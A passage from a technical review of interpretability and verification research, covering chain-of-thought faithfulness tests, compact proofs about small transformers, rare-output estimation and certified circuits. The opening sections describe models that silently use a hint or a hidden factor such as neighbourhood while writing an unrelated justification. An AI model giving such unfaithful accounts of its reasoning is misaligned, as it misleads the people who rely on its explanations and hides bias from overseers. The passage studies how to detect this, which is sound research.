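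A model that needs written steps to solve hard problems can still use a hint without mentioning it. Copying a suggested answer takes very little computation, so the model can do it in a single forward pass while writing an unrelated argument. The argument's faithfulness is therefore most doubtful when the real reason for the answer is simple.

### When the origin of an answer matters

If only the correctness of an answer matters, a checked proof is enough, however it was found. Mathematicians can accept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November 2026 without knowing how an AI system found it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that nobody knows exactly how AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, makes its predictions, but that they seem to work. She still wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that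 people can trust them in fields where answers are harder to check.

Suppose a bank's policy allows it to refuse applicants below a certain income but doesn't require it to. A model refuses one of these applicants and cites the policy. Its argument that the refusal is allowed is valid even if the model based the decision on the applicant's neighbourhood. The model might approve someone with the same income from another neighbourhood and give a valid argument that the approval is allowed. Checking both arguments for validity would not reveal the bias or predict the model's next decision.

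One remedy is to test what the written argument implies about other inputs. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), a position paper, describes a test that changes the factors the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. In the bank example, though, the decisive test is to change the neighbourhood, which the model never mentioned, so someone has to think of testing it.

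Internal evidence can suggest such a test. In the cosine example, the graph showed that the model derived 0.8 from the user's suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore expected a different suggestion to change the reasoning, and the model consistently produced steps that ended at the new suggestion. For √0.64, the graph showed no such influence, and the model kept finding the correct answer whatever the user suggested. However, the researchers chose artificial prompts and had a clear idea of what they would find. Their method also could not explain why the model used the suggestion.

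For some structured tasks, people can avoid this problem by having the model write formulas or code and letting a program compute the answer from them, so that the written steps determine the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that this method does not extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into symbols. The method also does not explain why the model wrote those particular steps.

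Newer methods try to compare text and computation across many prompts. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks the content of a model's internal states and its written text as the reasoning proceeds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the internal states and the text developed more similarly when the reasoning was faithful than when it was not, especially near the end.

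Similarity alone is weak evidence, because a network can represent a concept without using it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look for concepts that are active both when a model writes its reasoning and when it answers directly. They then ablate these shared concepts and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. The results often differed from those of similarity-based measures. Their test uses the direct answer as its standard, so it suits questions the model can answer without written steps. On tasks like the cup problem, a model that answers directly can only guess, so there is no successful direct computation to compare with the text.

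## Does understanding a network make proofs about it shorter?

Ablation and patching can show that a component matters, but they don't measure how much of a network an explanation accounts for. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring this by using the explanation to prove that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. Running the network on every input gives the exact share and requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a share almost as high with far less computation.

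The proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument, written once, that a certain program never returns a number above the true accuracy of any network with a given design. The second is the record of running that program on one network's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. The theorem is about the network's behaviour, and the explanation only helps to shorten the proof, so a wrong explanation can make the theorem weaker but not false.

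### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention layer with a single head and no feed-forward network. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

The researchers first worked out the mechanism with ordinary interpretability methods. The last position, where the network makes its prediction, attends more to larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of its position, so 50 gets about 98% of the attention in the input (12, 50, 30, 47) and about 53% even in (49, 49, 50, 49). Attending to a number raises that number's output score more than any other's, so the network copies what it attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about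 one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

A first shortcut relies on attention adding up contributions from the four positions. For (12, 50, 30, 47), the network scores 50 above a given wrong answer if a certain sum, with one term from each position, is positive. Suppose the sum is positive for (12, 50, 12, 47) and for (30, 50, 30, 47). The sum for the original input is the average of these two, apart from small effects of the order of the numbers, so it is positive too. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the least favourable order for each. The number of cases is proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴, which is why Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

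The advantage increases with input length. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs to run, while the estimated computation for the cubic proof would rise only about sixfold.

Making the proofs even shorter requires treating parts of the network separately. For example, the last number also affects the output directly, without passing through attention. Instead of checking this effect for every combination of last and largest number, the proof finds the most harmful effect that any last number could have and assumes that it always occurs. The paper compares this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained part with whatever value does the most damage.

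Taking the worst case for each part separately can make the bound much weaker than necessary. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two quantities, which are 10 and 0 when the largest number has one value, and 0 and 10 when it has another. The lead is 10 in both cases, but adding the two minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by averaging one quantity for each largest number and adding that average to the other quantity before they take the minimums. In the example, this recovers the full lead of 10.

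The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies, with accuracy bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Sub-cubic with a simplified direct effect of the last number | 63.3% | 2²¹ |
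| The same, with a cruder bound on the remaining error | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof in the table guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, although it describes the same networks and takes about as many operations as the proof above it.

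The quality of the explanation also matters when the length of the proof is fixed. Some short proofs replace the table of attention scores with a simple pattern that depends only on the size of the number attended to. Networks that followed this pattern more closely tended to get better bounds. In the clearest case, how closely they followed it accounted for about 41% of the variation in bounds between networks.

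These results support the idea that understanding shortens proofs, at least for this task. But the researchers had found the mechanism before they wrote the proofs, and they say the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. They also could not find a much shorter way to verify the copying step. They think this is because they don't fully understand how the weights implement copying.

### Why small errors add up

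The simple pattern describes the attention scores very well, because it is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the table. Calculating the full table takes many operations, so Gross and colleagues also tried to simplify each of the matrices that produce it. Each simplification introduced a small error. When they assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

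For example, suppose each output of a layer is a sum of 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.03 or −0.03, and each input is off by 0.01. If the signs of the errors and weights are unrelated, most of the errors cancel, and the output is typically off by about 0.01. In the worst case, all the errors add up, and the output is off by 0.3. After three such layers, the typical error is still about 0.01, but the worst-case bound is 270.

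A proof could avoid this by showing that the errors cancel. The direct way to show this is to multiply out the matrices, which is the computation the short proof was supposed to skip. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, some true statements about large networks have no short proof, however well people understand the main mechanism.

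### Modular addition and rearrangements

Two follow-up studies applied the method to networks with nonlinear neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where counting restarts at 0 after 58, so 50 + 20 = 11. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the feed-forward layer and what comes out, but had checked the step in between only by trying all inputs.

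Yip and colleagues found that the layer's neurons together approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is a frequency that is a multiple of 2π/59, and φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the integral, which is the area under a curve. The curve's slope has a known maximum, so the widths and positions of the rectangles give a limit on the error that holds for all inputs.

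For the main network, this method proved that the error was at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. A bound of 100% or more would be uninformative. The actual error was only 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because the curve lies above some rectangles and below others, so much of the error cancels, and the researchers don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. The theorem bounds only this layer's error, not the share of sums that the network gets right.

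The explanation requires every neuron's input and output frequencies to match, which was true in 100 of 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Even in the main network, a formula from earlier work fit the final outputs better than the integral did. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, which helps the network with inputs where the main mechanism gives a weak signal.

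Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms for how such networks work. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and proposed a third explanation that combines the two teams' observations.

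Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the right answer's lead in it. It then bounds how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must give the right answer too. Because of the idealised network's symmetry, the lead is the same for every input, and a single run is enough to find it.

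The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. They guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. In many of the networks where the proofs failed, the researchers looked inside and found specific ways in which the network departed from the explanation. In some, for example, the neurons did not cover all the pairs of vectors that the algorithm needs.

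One of the earlier explanations, based on sets of rearrangements called cosets, gave a bound of 0% for every network. The original evidence for it included interventions on the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results still appeared to support it. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for the explanation. The bound of 0% is not strong evidence against it either, because the bound also depends on how efficiently someone translated the informal explanation into a proof.

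### Larger models

Someone had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this for language models. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. If its features reconstruct the final layer accurately, and the reconstruction gives low loss (a measure of prediction error), then the original network must also have low loss. Let εₗ be a bound on the reconstruction error at layer l. Then

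εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify an error and δₗ is the error the layer adds. Much of δₗ arises because several features affect the same neuron at once, and the neuron's response to all of them is not the sum of its responses to each.

The researchers applied this to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were informative within a single feed-forward layer but too loose to prove anything about the whole model.

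The error term was still useful for training better crosscoders. Penalising interactions between features made one feature account for much more of each neuron's input. Keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron and token in one layer preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the features easier to reason about, but it doesn't give a proof for the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations because they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple, but note that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

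### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case assumptions with typical ones might be one way to avoid compounding errors. Heuristic arguments do this systematically. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed basing such arguments on a single principle. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) summarises it as presuming that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary. Mathematicians already reason like this. The 2024 paper notes that Terence Tao used the principle to explain why the ABC conjecture, an unproved claim about whole numbers, is probably true.

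Suppose two neurons in a network are each active on 10% of inputs, and the network gives a harmful answer when both are active. Without further information, one can prove only that both are active on between 0% and 10% of inputs. If one presumes the neurons are independent, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Now somebody discovers that both neurons respond to the same word. If their covariance, a measure of how much they vary together, is 0.04, the estimate becomes

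0.1 × 0.1 + 0.04 = 5%

An argument can therefore raise or lower the estimate, while a proved bound stays true whatever people learn later. The difference between the two methods' results grows with the size of the problem. If the harmful answer required six such neurons to be active at once, presuming independence would give an estimate of one in a million, but the provable upper bound would still be 10%.

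The principle is simple but hard to apply consistently. Christiano and colleagues left open how to find a general procedure that turns a set of heuristic arguments into a reasonable estimate. One of their proposals uses cumulants, which extend covariance to three or more quantities. If all pairwise correlations are known, the procedure assumes no further correlations among three or more quantities unless someone points them out.

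### Estimating rare outputs

Rare events are a good test for this approach, because random sampling usually misses them. A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs may still occur in a widely used system. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would choose a particular next token when given random inputs. They used eight kinds of input, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters.

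Wu and Hilton selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that favours those that trigger the token, then weights each sample to correct for the change in distribution. An input that is 100,000 times more likely under the new distribution than under the original has a weight of 1/100,000. If 1% of the samples trigger the token and all of these have that weight, the token's estimated probability is 0.01 / 100,000, or one in ten million.

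Activation extrapolation works without finding any such input. The better of the two versions Wu and Hilton tried splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so the first part from any run can be combined with the second part from any other. This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of these would produce the token.

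Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs that produce a given output can fail where reasoning about the model succeeds. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but treating the outputs as random gives a sensible estimate of that hash's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

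Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and found that the ranking of methods depends on how they are scored. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's score was undefined for zero, so they had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's score accepts zeros and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, or the reverse.

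They also introduced a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with typical activation vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If 10% of the vectors pass each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation won because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may be the better error for a safety check, although it causes false alarms.

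All these experiments used small models, inputs with independently drawn tokens, and outputs of one token. A developer worried about a single token could block it. Wu and Hilton say the dangerous behaviours people care about probably involve long texts or actions in the outside world, which these methods don't yet cover.

### Estimates without running the network

Much of this work takes place at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the more concrete goal the group set itself in 2025, which is to outperform random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The underlying conjecture is the matching sampling principle. According to Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, it holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that reasons from the network's structure should be able to estimate it at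 least as well.

This claim is bold because it would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strengths, without having them play. The researchers allow the method to use information about how the networks were trained.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for a simple case, estimating the average output of feed-forward networks with random weights over random inputs. Their method starts with the means and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without ever running the network on an input. Depending on the accuracy required, it also tracks correlations among three or four neurons and ignores those of higher order.

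In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling if the layers are wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

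The new method's advantage was especially clear for rare events. With a computing budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The new method's typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller.

Trained networks are much harder to estimate, because training creates correlations that random weights don't have. The researchers tested this indirectly by using their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than the usual method, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights became less random. They suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part, which would need an explanation, and a random remainder. The compact proofs failed on this kind of remainder because they had to allow for the worst case.

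### From guarantees to estimates

We know in which direction a proved bound can be wrong. If the cubic proof guarantees 95.31% accuracy, the true accuracy is at least that high. A heuristic estimate can be too high or too low, and it lacks the confidence level that a statistical certificate provides. For example, Parulekar and Liu's method greatly underestimated some probabilities for hexadecimal inputs because the distribution they fitted to the activations had the wrong shape.

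The cubic proof also establishes which inputs it covers, so a user could check whether (12, 50, 30, 47) is one of them. A user can't tell from an estimated failure rate of one in a billion whether a particular input will fail, and an attacker who can choose the input may find one that does.

It is also difficult to know when to trust an estimate. If the true probability is one in a billion, researchers can check the estimate against billions of samples, but if it is one in 10²⁰, they cannot draw enough samples and have to rely on theory. The theorem by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues limits only the average error over all random networks of a certain kind, so the error for a particular network could be much larger.

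This matters most if developers use the estimates in training. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train it until the estimate is acceptably small. Such training could make the model safer, or it could produce correlations that the estimator misses. In the two-neuron example, the estimate would fall from 5% to 1% if the neurons stopped responding to the same word, but also if they became correlated without anyone noticing. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate when a model is trained to lower its estimate, and nobody has yet built one for trained language models.

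## Can a claim about a model's internal mechanism be proved?

Compact proofs guarantee how often a network answers correctly, and the explanation of its mechanism only makes them shorter. To prove the explanation, researchers need a specification that covers the network's internal values as well as its inputs and outputs.

### Four choices behind a circuit claim

A claim such as "this circuit is responsible for the behaviour" is too vague for a verifier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* turns it into a condition that a program can check. A circuit C is faithful to the network G if

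‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in Z

where α stands for the values that the ablation gives to everything outside the circuit. Someone has to choose the set of inputs Z, the outputs to compare, the ablation α and the tolerance δ, and each choice can change the verdict.

Whether a claim about a circuit is true can depend on the input range, the ablation and the tolerance for error. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) returns the absolute value of x. Suppose the proposed circuit is just the first neuron, and the ablation sets the second neuron to 0. The circuit matches the network exactly if x ranges from 0 to 1, but not if x ranges from −1 to 1, because at x = −1 the network returns 1 and the circuit returns 0. If the ablation instead sets the second neuron to its average over the range from −1 to 1, which is 0.25, the circuit's output is 0.25 too high for every x from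 0 to 1. On that range, the claim is then true with a tolerance of 0.3 and false with a tolerance of 0.1.

In a language model, the choice of outputs matters just as much. A circuit for the Dallas prompt might only have to score "Austin" above "Sacramento", or it might have to reproduce the model's score for every token in the vocabulary.

### Axioms for explanations

Faithfulness in this sense concerns only the circuit's output. A claim about intermediate steps also needs a way to translate activations into the quantities that the explanation mentions. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, borrow one from program analysis. They write the explanation as a short program with as many steps as the network has stages. One function translates activations into the program's values, and another translates them back. Their four axioms require the following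 to hold for a large enough share of inputs:

1. Running the network's first stages and translating the result gives the same values as running the program's first steps.
2. Each step of the program, applied to the translated output of the stage before, gives the same values as the network's next stage.
3. Replacing the network's first stages with the program's first steps leaves the final output unchanged.
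4. Replacing any single stage with the corresponding step leaves the final output unchanged.

Checking each step separately, as in the second and fourth axioms, is not enough. If ten steps each fail on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program can be wrong on half of them.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. The task is to decide whether a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)" can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right 99.76% of the time. Its first layer seems to collect the two parts of each clause at one position. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to whether the formula is true under particular assignments of true and false to the variables. If any of these neurons is active enough, the network answers that the formula can be true.

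The researchers described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if at least one of them makes the formula true. The other description uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Description | Formulas for which it gets the neurons wrong | Formulas for which using it changes the output |
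|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | up to 30.9% | up to 0.3% |
| Decision trees | up to 18.2% | up to 1.3% |

A test that looked only at the output would have favoured the simple lists, although they describe the neurons less accurately.

These percentages are upper limits with 95% confidence, calculated from a sample of formulas, so they are statistical evidence and not proofs. They also depend on what counts as a match. The account of the first layer fitted every test formula when "A or B" counted as the same clause as "B or A", but it could fail for up to 85% of formulas if the order has to match too.

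The choice mattered even more for a second network, which adds numbers modulo 113. An existing explanation of this network fitted perfectly when Palumbo and colleagues treated two internal states as equal whenever they led to the same result, but it failed on every input when they compared the values of one stage rounded to one decimal place.

### Circuits with proved guarantees

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves claims about a circuit's output instead of checking them by sampling. An ordinary verifier analyses one network, but a faithfulness claim compares the circuit with the full network. The researchers therefore copy the network, set everything outside the circuit to its ablation value in the copy, and join the copy and the original into one larger network in which both receive the same input. The verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs over a perturbation ball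 around each image.

Because both halves depend on the same input, bounds that track this dependence can be much tighter than separate bounds on the two outputs.

A second kind of guarantee covers the ablation. The components outside the circuit can take any values they would have on any input in a given region, rather than one fixed value. The circuit's output must stay within the tolerance for all of these values.

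To find circuits, the researchers started with the whole network and removed components one at a time, as long as the faithfulness condition still held. They checked this condition on sampled inputs in one version of the search and with the verifier α,β-CROWN in the other. They then checked whether each circuit was robust, meaning it stayed within the tolerance throughout the perturbation balls.

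| Images | Sampling: robust circuits | Sampling: time | Verifier: robust circuits | Verifier: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 100% | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 100% | 991 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 100% | 612 s |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 100% | 180 s |

The verifier-based search scores 100% automatically because it removes a component only if it can prove that the condition still holds. The failure of most circuits from the sampling search is more informative. Certified circuits needed few extra components, averaging 19.2 filters on CIFAR-10 compared with 16.5 for circuits from the sampling search. But finding a certified circuit took nearly 50 minutes, about 13,000 times as long as the sampling search.

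### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit, since it should be the easiest to understand. The same paper uses a toy network to distinguish four kinds of minimality. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The output combines all six terms with XOR. Identical terms cancel in pairs, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also returns x₂ for every input.

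| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ looks minimal under a test that removes one component at a time, because v₂ and v₃ cancel only as a pair. Removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful on its own. The circuit v₂, v₄ has no superfluous components, but it computes x₂ by a longer route than v₁ does. Even a proof that a circuit is subset-minimal therefore does not rule out a different, smaller circuit.

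Removing components one at a time is guaranteed to reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition, because adding v₂ to the faithful circuit {v₁} makes it unfaithful. The researchers prove that the condition holds if a circuit must satisfy both of their guarantees at once and the allowed ablation values meet certain requirements.

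To approach the smallest circuit, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If two blocking sets share no component, every faithful circuit needs at least two components. More generally, the size of the smallest selection that includes a component from every known blocking set is a lower limit on circuit size. In some experiments, the circuits from the one-at-a-time search reached this limit, which proves that they were as small as possible.

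All the networks in these experiments classify images or process camera views. The method needs many verifier queries for each circuit, so the verifiers' difficulties with large transformers also limit the method.

### Certified attention heads

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar methods to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of language models. They study attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each compute their own queries, keys and values. They mainly ask whether a head still gives the most attention to the same token when every number in the prompt's token vectors can change by up to ε. They also bound how much attention a head gives to a chosen group of tokens and how evenly it spreads its attention.

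Their bounds extend zonotopes by allowing products of error terms, which keeps the product of query and key exact, and by adding constraints, such as the requirement that a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights of three tokens lie between 0.45 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. If the weights could vary independently, the second token might get 0.5 while the first got only 0.45. But the first and third tokens together get at least 0.65, so the second gets at most 0.35, which is always less than the first.

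Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small "duplicate token heads" because they look back from a repeated word to its first occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences that repeat a name. With ε = 0.0005, they could certify that the most-attended token stayed the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. With ε = 0.001, they could certify this in 57 sentences for the first head and none for the second. With ε = 0.002, they could not certify it in any sentence for either head.

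They say this difference cannot be seen by inspecting single inputs. However, even without perturbation, the robust head behaved as its label suggests in all 60 sentences and the other in only 36, so an ordinary test on enough sentences would also have told them apart.

A stable attention pattern doesn't mean that a head is important, either. In a model with 1,218 parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that, of two heads, the one with the more stable pattern was less useful. The task was to find a marked token that could be anywhere in the input, so a useful head had to move its attention. When they used this finding to choose which head to remove, the remaining model averaged 84.5% accuracy under attack over 20 training runs, compared with 78.5% when they used a standard measure of sensitivity.

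### A sampled term in the certificates

For heads beyond the first layer, the method approximates all the earlier computation with a linear function and adds an error term:

f(x₀ + d) = f(x₀) + J d + error

Here x₀ is the original input, d is the perturbation and J is the Jacobian at x₀. The error is small if the Jacobian changes little within the perturbation ball. A proof would need the largest change anywhere in the ball, which is too hard to compute for a transformer. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the change at 30 points, take the largest value and multiply it by a safety factor. The true maximum could still be larger than this estimate, so these certificates are not proofs by the usual definition of soundness.

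The researchers argue that soundness is preserved because a provable bound on the error also exists. But the true error can exceed their estimate and still be within that bound. In the small model where they compared the two, the provable bound was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. If the estimate is 1 and the bound is 75, the true error could be 10.

A similar shortcut did cause errors in the researchers' certificates for GPT-2's next token, which also multiply a sampled maximum by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, a search found counterexamples to two certified cases. The researchers then raised the factor to 2 and found none in the 450 cases they tested across two models. This is good evidence that the certificates are usually right, but it comes only from samples.

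The results for the amount of attention on chosen tokens in the first layer are harder to explain. The method certified 85.4% of 480 queries at ε = 0.005, but only 44.8% survived the search for counterexamples. A correct certificate rules out any counterexample, so if both percentages refer to the same property, many of these certificates must be false. For the most-attended token in GPT-2, the certified rate never exceeded the share of queries that survived the search. The comparison of the two heads also needs no sampled error term, because both are in the first layer.

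The largest model in the study was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. For heads in its second layer, the method certified the most-attended token in 41.1% of 384 queries at ε = 0.0005. The search failed to change that token in 90.9% of queries, so about half were neither certified nor refuted. The queries came from only three text samples, and each sample took about 2,700 seconds. Doubling ε reduced the certified share to 13.5%.

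### Does the certified region contain any other sentence?

A perturbation ball is useful for studying language only if it contains something a person might write. Zhang and colleagues compared the size of their balls with the distances between token vectors in BERT-tiny, a small text model. Even the two closest tokens differed by 0.030 in at least one entry. A radius ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of this distance, so replacing any token with another would give a point far outside the ball.

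This suggests that a certified ball contains only one real sentence, the original. The measurement comes from BERT-tiny's vocabulary and may not carry over exactly to GPT-2. If it does, the certificates for the two duplicate token heads cover 60 sentences and nearby vectors that don't correspond to any sentence. The certificates could still be useful against an attacker who can change the token vectors directly, but they don't show that a head treats a reworded sentence the same way.

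The researchers also tested regions that contain several sentences. Each region included the vectors for five paraphrases of equal length and everything between them, and was up to 3,500 times as wide as the balls. On BERT-tiny, one head in the first layer kept the same most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set of paraphrases, and the other did so in 0% to 57%. Both heads had passed almost every test in the small balls. Testing these larger regions comes closer to testing a claim about language, although they still omit paraphrases of different lengths.

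### Rebuilding a model so that a circuit can be verified

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, first tried to find exact circuits for two tasks in a model about the size of GPT-2 small. One task was to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark, and the other was to close a square or curly bracket. Both require the same algorithm, which is to find the opening symbol and copy its type.

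The first bracket circuit was correct on all 256 prompts used to find it but failed on 9 of 256 new ones. The second, from an attempt with more prompts, failed on one new prompt. The third was correct on all 512 new prompts, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model. The quotation circuits from the first two attempts were correct on all the new prompts, but the third, with 17 connections, failed on one of 512. The two tasks need the same algorithm, so their difficulty doesn't explain why the bracket behaviour was so much more spread out in the model.

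Somani then rebuilt the model to make a quotation circuit provable. The model already used piecewise-linear versions of softmax and the activation function, and Somani had removed its normalisation. These changes raised its prediction loss only from 3.134 to 3.206. Somani next replaced the attention scoring in two heads with short programs that select tokens by their identity and position.

When Somani retrained the whole model after this replacement, the model learned to solve the task without the programs. The final version therefore keeps every other parameter fixed and trains only the output of the program heads. Removing these heads leaves the rest of the model exactly as it was before training, so training cannot have created a new way to solve the task without them.

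The resulting circuit has three connections. The token vectors feed the first feed-forward layer, this layer feeds one program head, and the head determines the scores of the two quotation marks. Somani proved four properties over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit chooses the same quotation mark as a reference program on every prompt.
- **Invariance:** changes to irrelevant content don't change its choice.
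- **Necessity:** deleting any of the three connections changes the choice on some prompts, in this case 640 for each connection.
- **Robustness:** changing every entry of the final vector by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

The robustness proof is simple because each score is a linear function of the final vector. Let m be the lead of the chosen mark, and let u and v be the weight vectors for the two scores. A change of at most ε in every entry can reduce the lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between u and v. The choice is therefore safe exactly when

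m > ε × ‖u − v‖₁

If the lead is 3 and the differences add up to 200, any change below 0.015 per entry is safe.

The necessity result applies only within the circuit. Before inserting the programs, Somani removed the two heads they would replace, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98%), so it has another route that handles those prompts. Somani does not claim that the original model used the three-connection circuit or that the rebuilt model is correct on other prompts, and a solver found a counterexample outside the 1,280.

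### What a solver adds to a list of prompts

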